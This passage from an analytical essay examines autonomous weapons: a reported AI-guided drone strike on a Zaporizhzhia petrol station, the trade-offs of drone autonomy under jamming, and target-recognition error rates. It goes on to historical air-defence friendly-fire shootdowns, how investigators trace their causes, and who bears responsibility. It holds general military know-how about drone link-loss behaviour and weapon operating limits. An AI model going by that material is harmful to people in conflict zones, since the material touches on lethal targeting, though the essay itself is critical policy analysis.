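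Terminal guidance delegates little as long as the pilot has chosen a specific object. A drone that loses its link 500 m out and flies at 25 m/s flies without the pilot's control for 20 seconds. In that time a bus could pull in beside a targeted truck, or the truck's crew could climb out with their hands up, and the pilot could no longer stop the attack. Still, a person chose the target only 20 seconds earlier. The software can also switch to a similar vehicle nearby, so the pilot needs to know what else is parked there.

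### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that people had sent the drone to the station and its software then chose a target there, most likely propane tanks.

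Investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and no antennas. The data on the module from the July attack was unencrypted, and officials said it contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack. Reporters saw two drones that had survived other attacks intact. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer inside was its product.

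This evidence varies in strength. A drone without an antenna could just be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The computer proves little more, although Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. A drone can also use one just to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The code is the strongest evidence, because it would show what the software was looking for. But the description of it given to reporters came from Ukrainian officials, and Russia hasn't confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting.

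Even if the code does what the officials say, it doesn't show what happened in the final seconds. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so nobody can tell from the point of impact whether it had already locked on to a tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. The deaths may have resulted from poor obstacle avoidance rather than a bad choice of target.

Some headlines were also too broad. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described what experts believed to be the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop, but landmines have long killed people without anyone's approval. Bondar claimed only that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting system.

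People made the most important decision, where to send the drone, before it arrived. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. A petrol station in a city is ordinarily a civilian object with civilians around it. If the drone's operators sent it there for no military reason, the attack was wrong whichever tank the software selected, and it would have been just as wrong if a pilot with a perfect link had chosen the tank.

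### Jamming, lost pilots and mass

Armies have stronger reasons to use drones that choose their own targets than this attack suggests. Jamming can prevent a pilot from picking a target. Pilots have also become prime targets, and the Ukrainian losses described earlier show how quickly a unit can run out of pilots. If a drone needs no pilot, its crew can launch it and leave.

The argument from mass is that the number of trained people limits the number of attacks. If each flight takes ten minutes and each pilot flies one drone at a time, ten pilots can carry out 60 attacks an hour. Terminal guidance barely changes this, because it frees the pilot only for the last few seconds. If the drones fly to the area by themselves and a pilot spends one minute choosing each target, the same ten pilots can carry out 600 attacks an hour. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the flight, and a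 person can still choose the target.

This arrangement needs a working link for one minute. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits their range. The case for letting a drone choose its targets is strongest where neither radio nor cable will work, the targets are distinctive and no civilians remain in the area.

Some experts go further and argue that weapons should have AI, because a drone that examines its target is safer than a shell, which can't. That is true if both go to the same place and the software can only call off the attack. But a drone that can choose among objects may also attack something that nobody would have shelled. A commander should compare using the drone with what she would have done without it, which might be not to attack.

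Recognition is the main weakness. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. In an evacuated area with 50 military trucks and two civilian ones, drones using the model would attack 45 military trucks and almost never a civilian one. If there were 1,000 civilian trucks instead, as on a busy road, the drones would attack the same 45 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so almost a third of the attacks would be on civilian trucks.

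Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, says these weapons can't distinguish a combatant from a child. That is too sweeping, since camera images are often enough to distinguish an adult from a small child. Her point about context is stronger, since recognising surrender is as hard with a camera as with the sensors discussed earlier.

She also objects to the pace. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in Iran in four days, which she compares with more than six months of bombing against the Islamic State group. The law judges each strike separately, and she asks whether the law has fallen behind if a thousand lawful strikes in one day kill thousands of civilians. A slower campaign against the same targets could kill as many people, but it would give the attacker time to learn from its mistakes. If a flawed database misidentifies one site in 200,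 a force that strikes 1,000 sites in a day makes about five mistakes before anyone can investigate the first, while a force that strikes 50 a day could find the fault after one or two mistakes and correct the rest of the list.

### Which operating limits work on land

Some of the operating limits used in air defence also work on land, but several depend on conditions that exist only in the air or at sea.

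| Limit in air defence | Nearest equivalent on land | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Area of automatic fire | A zone on the map | Well on an evacuated front, badly in a town; a drone without satellite navigation may misjudge its position |
| Time | A limit on how long the drone may search | Works without a radio link, but people can enter the zone within minutes |
| Target profile | Shape, heat or radar emissions | Well for radars and tanks, badly for trucks and buildings; no profile shows whether a person has surrendered |
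| Number of shots | Number of drones launched | Well, since a one-way drone attacks only once |
| Protected corridors | Evacuation routes and lists of protected sites | Only as well as the lists are kept, and civilians may have to leave the routes |
| Coded radio reply | Beacons on friendly vehicles | Partly for friendly troops, not at all for civilians |
| Veto | A call-off by radio | Fails under jamming unless the drone breaks off when it loses the link |

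The area and time limits are weaker on land because the commander can't know who is there. Suppose drones may search a zone with a 2 km radius for 20 minutes. A car at 15 m/s covers 18 km in that time, so any car within 20 km of the centre could drive into the zone. An airport can tell the air base about every flight before a missile raid, but nobody keeps such a list of cars or of people sheltering in cellars.

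A drone's response to a lost link should depend on whether a person has already chosen the target. If a pilot has marked a tank in an open field, the drone can reasonably finish the attack. If nobody has marked a target, it should break off or destroy itself where it can do no harm. Most ground targets will still be there for another drone, whereas an air-defence battery can't always hold its fire when its crew fails to answer, because the missile is still approaching.

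Strikes on fixed sites also need a limit on the age of target records, which air defence hardly requires. A radar updates its tracks every few seconds, whereas the record of a building may be ten years old. A force could set a maximum age, such as 90 days since someone last compared the record with new images, and have the software keep older entries off the strike list. By CNN's account, commanders in the Iran war saw warnings about old records and went ahead, so the software would have to block the target until someone had reviewed it. That would have taken many fixed sites off the list for the first day, but most would still have been there to strike on the second.

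## Investigating wrong engagements and assigning responsibility

A force that has shot down the wrong aircraft must find the cause before it can correct a setting, retrain a crew or punish anybody. The table lists the main air-defence errors with official findings, and one friendly-fire loss from the 2026 war with Iran.

| Loss | Who or what decided to fire | Time available | What the machine showed | What the crew did | Finding |
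|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, by USS Vincennes, 1988 (290 dead) | The captain | 3 min 40 s from his first warning | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Reported a descending fighter | A mistake, but a prudent decision |
| British Tornado, by a Patriot battery, March 2003 (2 dead) | The crew, on the software's label | About 1 min | A missile homing on the battery's radar | Trusted the label | Labelling rules too broad, no link to headquarters |
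| US Navy F/A-18, by a Patriot battery, April 2003 (1 dead) | The battery, in automatic mode | Not published | A ballistic missile | Made the launchers ready | The battery mistook a jet for a missile |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, by an Iranian Tor battery, 2020 (176 dead) | The operator | Under 1 min | A target approaching Tehran | Fired without an answer from headquarters | Radar misaligned, operator broke procedure |
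| US Navy F/A-18, by USS Gettysburg, 2024 (crew survived) | The captain | Not published | An "unknown" track | Took it for a cruise missile | A wrong and avoidable decision |
| Three US F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 (crews survived) | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Not published | Reportedly, hostile aircraft | Reportedly fired three missiles | Friendly fire, cause not published |

### Iran Air 655

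On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between takeoff and the shootdown. The airliner kept climbing and sent a civilian transponder code throughout, but crew members told the captain that an F-14 was descending towards the ship.

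The F-14 label probably came from one console. An operator selected the airliner's track at take-off, but the area from which his console picked up coded replies stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds because he had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply that he attributed to the airliner. Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested that a crew member who was sure of an attack had unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief.

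The crew had chances to catch the mistake. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Headquarters agreed to the engagement but had no time to verify the ship's information, so its agreement was not an independent check. The captain also declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and waited until it was about 10 miles away. At 380 knots, this gave the crew about 95 more seconds, during which he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending.

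Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the combat system's data had been his only source. An automatic mode might still have shot down the airliner, depending on its rules. One of the ship's rules labelled high-altitude tracks as enemies only if they were faster than 1,150 knots, three times the speed of the Airbus. But headquarters had told ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A mode that fired at anything with that label within 20 miles would have shot the airliner down sooner than the captain did.

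### The Patriot shoot-downs and reviews

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were written to cover such missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet could fit the rules. The Tornado's equipment for sending coded identification replies had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the battery's crew had waited before firing.

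Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic-missile track led an officer to order the launchers made ready. She meant to prepare for a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board's 2005 review blamed a combination of weaknesses, including unreliable coded queries and Patriot crews' lack of the wider airspace picture that other units had. The board wanted operators to have more control because the battery's largely automatic operation did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

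The psychologist John Hawley examined earlier decisions and argued that engineers had automated one function after another without working out what job this left for the crew. The Army then trained crews in fixed drills and taught them to trust the software, although tests in the 1980s had revealed problems with how Patriot classified tracks. He wanted training that taught crews to question the system, and postings long enough for them to become experts.

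The Army revised the classification software and added satellite radios that connected Patriot battalions to higher headquarters. The decision to stop using the fully automatic modes could have saved the F/A-18 but not the Tornado, which a crew had fired at. Hawley's proposals on training address the Tornado case better, but in 2017 he still thought the Army did not prepare its crews adequately.

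### Flight 752, the Gettysburg and Kuwait

Iran's Revolutionary Guards were expecting an American attack when they shot down flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020. According to Iran's accident investigators, a crew had moved its Tor short-range battery without realigning the radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran seemed to be flying towards the city. The operator's message to headquarters did not get through. His orders were to hold fire if he got no reply, but he launched two missiles. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner, but criticised Iran for leaving the airspace open and for not explaining why its safeguards had failed.

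On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was sailing in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman when it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an unreliable data link, faults in the coded-query system, and a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The crew on watch did not know the coded-query system had failed.

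According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. After the first report of a shot, the carrier group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post, claims that one operator on the Gettysburg had correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions. He seems to have reported this by pressing a button, but the report apparently got stuck in the computer and never reached the captain.

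Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him, and also found failures at several other levels. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites insufficient joint training and a crew that did not challenge errors forcefully enough. It leaves out the equipment faults, although a Navy officer told reporters, according to TWZ, that the coded-query problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

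Less is known about the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in a statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. Wall Street Journal sources, cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles after the jets appeared on radar and Kuwaiti forces declared them hostile. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the jets as friendly-fire losses. If a pilot did fire the missiles, the case has little bearing on automatic modes in ground-based defences.

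### What the cases have in common

People decided to fire in at least four of the six losses, and an automatic mode is known to have fired in only one, so requiring human approval does not reliably prevent wrong engagements. The Vincennes and Tornado cases also support opposite conclusions about how much crews should trust their machines. The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if it had relied more on its machine, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on its machine and killed two allies.

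Both crews could have checked the label against independent evidence. On the Vincennes, the officer who passed on the reports of a descent had the correct altitude on his console. The Patriot crew had no figure that would have settled the matter, but it could have waited to see whether the supposed missile kept flying like one.

Identification was the weak step in every case whose cause is public. The coded replies used to identify aircraft failed or misled the crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the battery that shot down the Tornado. If a force adds an approval step but leaves its identification equipment unreliable, the approving officer gets the same bad information as the machine.

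### The engagements that nobody counts

The table can't show which mode makes fewer mistakes, because governments investigate failures and seldom publish figures for the engagements that went right. Suppose a navy makes 10,000 engagements with a person's approval and 500 automatically. If ten of the approved engagements and two of the automatic ones are wrong, the approved engagements produce five times as many inquiries, but the automatic mode has the higher error rate, 0.4% against 0.1%. If the navy had instead made 5,000 automatic engagements with the same two errors, that mode's error rate would be 0.04%, and the list of inquiries would be the same.

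Even those rates leave out the cases in which crews rightly held fire. An officer on USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the Airbus to be no threat, but the public knows this only because the Vincennes shot it down. Seck reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, a near miss that might never have become public if the first jet had not been lost.

Successful defence is also hard to count. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Truman's group shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones around the time of the Gettysburg's mistake, but it doesn't give the mode for each engagement. A navy could solve much of this problem by recording the mode of every engagement, and every shot that a supervisor stopped, whether or not anything went wrong. It could give testers the totals while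 keeping the details secret.

Inquiries into missiles that got through a ship's defenses also affect later decisions to fire, and an inquiry that looks only at the latest kind of mistake can make the opposite mistake more likely. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not fired, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The US Navy then made it clearer that captains need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on the Vincennes's captain, whose ship shot down an Iranian airliner a year later.

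### Tracing the cause

First accounts are unreliable. The Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet, but the aircraft was an Airbus airliner that was above 12,000 feet and climbing when the ship fired. One crew member remembered 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. When an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, early assessments blamed an Iranian missile. A day later, according to The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE*, reports pointed to another American fighter, though this remains unconfirmed.

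Investigators start by synchronizing the timestamps of all records. They need the tracks as the sensors measured them and the labels that the crew and the software gave those tracks. They also need radio and intercom recordings, the orders in force, and a record of every mode change, including when it happened and who made it. For a learned model, they need the exact software version and the data it received.

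Investigators also need to know what each person saw. Fogarty's team could recover the ship's radar data but not what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles. The team could establish that the ship had the aircraft's correct altitude, but could not tell from the data whether those officers had called it up. The large screens in front of them did not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later suggested adding it.

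Once investigators have established the sequence of events, they can change one element and test whether the shot would still have happened. For example, they can replay the recorded tracks through the software with a narrower target profile. Human decisions are harder to test this way, because good records can show what the crew knew without proving why it acted. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe had the same evidence and doubted that this report alone would have settled the matter.

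Investigators also have to examine the decisions of the people who set the limits. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The Tornado's crew died partly because of rules written long before the war. If investigators begin with the officer at the firing key, they may never ask who approved such rules or what testers knew about them.

Independence matters for the same reason. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and a headquarters under that command had agreed to the engagement. He concluded that the headquarters had been right to agree. That may have been fair, but the conclusion would have been more convincing from an investigator outside the command. In the Gettysburg case, the Navy published much of the technical record but blacked out the names and punishments, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the blame.

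### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argues in a 2007 essay, *Killer Robots*, that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to answer for a wrongful death. His premise is that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a weapon that learns from experience and makes choices nobody could predict.

Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrongly. It would also be unfair to blame a commander for a choice she neither made nor controlled. The machine can't be held responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Since he sees no other candidates, he concludes that using the weapon would be wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

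The argument is much weaker for a battery that follows written rules within limits its crew understands. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for the effects of ordinary weapons, even though they sometimes miss. He is concerned about machines whose choices no longer follow from their users' instructions. A learned model that engineers have frozen is somewhere between the two, because its rules don't change but nobody can read them.

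One view is that the commander must answer for a wrong engagement because she decided to use the weapon. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is of limited help here, because it makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, and a machine can't commit a crime. But the commander has her own duties, such as taking feasible precautions, and she can breach them when she switches on a mode. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility should be shared along the chain of command, because senior officers and politicians decide what a weapon may do and where. Criminal liability is narrower, since deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime but an honest mistake is not, and carelessness often leads to military discipline at most.

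A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court can identify a guilty individual. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay about $62 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice over flight 752 in 2023. Payment compensates families without requiring them to prove who made the mistake, but it can take years and may not change how anyone behaves. A state may also argue that a reasonable mistake broke no law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no law was broken.

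Engineers who design a weapon have a duty to test it, look for ways it can fail and tell its users what they find. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that officials should set a tolerable failure rate and engineers should answer for meeting it. If a weapon met a justified standard and still killed someone wrongly, they thought there might be no one to blame, as when a well-built bridge fails in an extraordinary storm. Courts have been reluctant to enforce these duties in wartime. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, and a US appeals court rejected their claims in 1992.

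These replies answer much of Sparrow's argument, because they include people he leaves out, such as the officials who approved the weapon. They don't guarantee a guilty person for every death, but Sparrow's premise that there must be one seems too strong, since careful soldiers using ordinary artillery also kill civilians in accidents that nobody could have foreseen. But officials can still be held responsible for fielding a weapon if they know they can't predict its failures.

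### An airliner hit in automatic mode

Suppose that during a missile raid, the officer at the air base raises the level for ten minutes and 16 shots, as her orders allow. The airport has told her that no civilian aircraft is within 110 km. But an airliner from abroad, diverted around a storm, enters the area unannounced. The battery correctly fires at a low missile. While the interceptor is in flight, the missile passes below the airliner on the same bearing. The software swaps the two tracks and steers the interceptor into the airliner.

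The officer raised the level, but responsibility depends on what the records reveal about everyone's part in the accident.

| What investigators find | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The officer never checked with the airport | The officer, for neglecting a precaution |
| Headquarters knew of the diversion and did not warn the base | The responsible officers at headquarters |
| The maker had seen tracks swap in tests and concealed it | The maker |
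| Officials approved the battery without testing it on crossing tracks | The officials who approved it |
| Everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the swap | No individual, though the state should pay and correct the fault |

An investigation may find more than one party at fault. If the officer skipped the call and the maker also hid the fault, each should answer for their own failure. In every case, the state should compensate the victims' families without waiting for investigators to settle how much each person contributed.

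Only the last finding leaves a real gap in individual responsibility. It should be rare here, because crossing tracks are a familiar problem that a competent test would cover. If a learned model had instead mistaken the airliner for a missile and nobody could explain the error, investigators would have to ask why officials accepted the model for use near civilian aircraft. Officials who had never tested it on airliners would struggle to argue that nobody could have known.

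The officer faces the opposite risk of being blamed for more than she controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bode and Watts similarly argue that air defence operators are unintentionally "set up to fail". The Gettysburg's captain lost his post, although some of the equipment faults behind his decision affected the whole fleet. His removal may still have been justified, since investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems on his ship.

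The officer at the base should be judged on what she knew or could reasonably have found out when she raised the level. If she made the checks and stayed within her orders, punishing her because the airliner crashed would teach other officers to keep approving shots by hand during a raid, even when that lets more missiles through.
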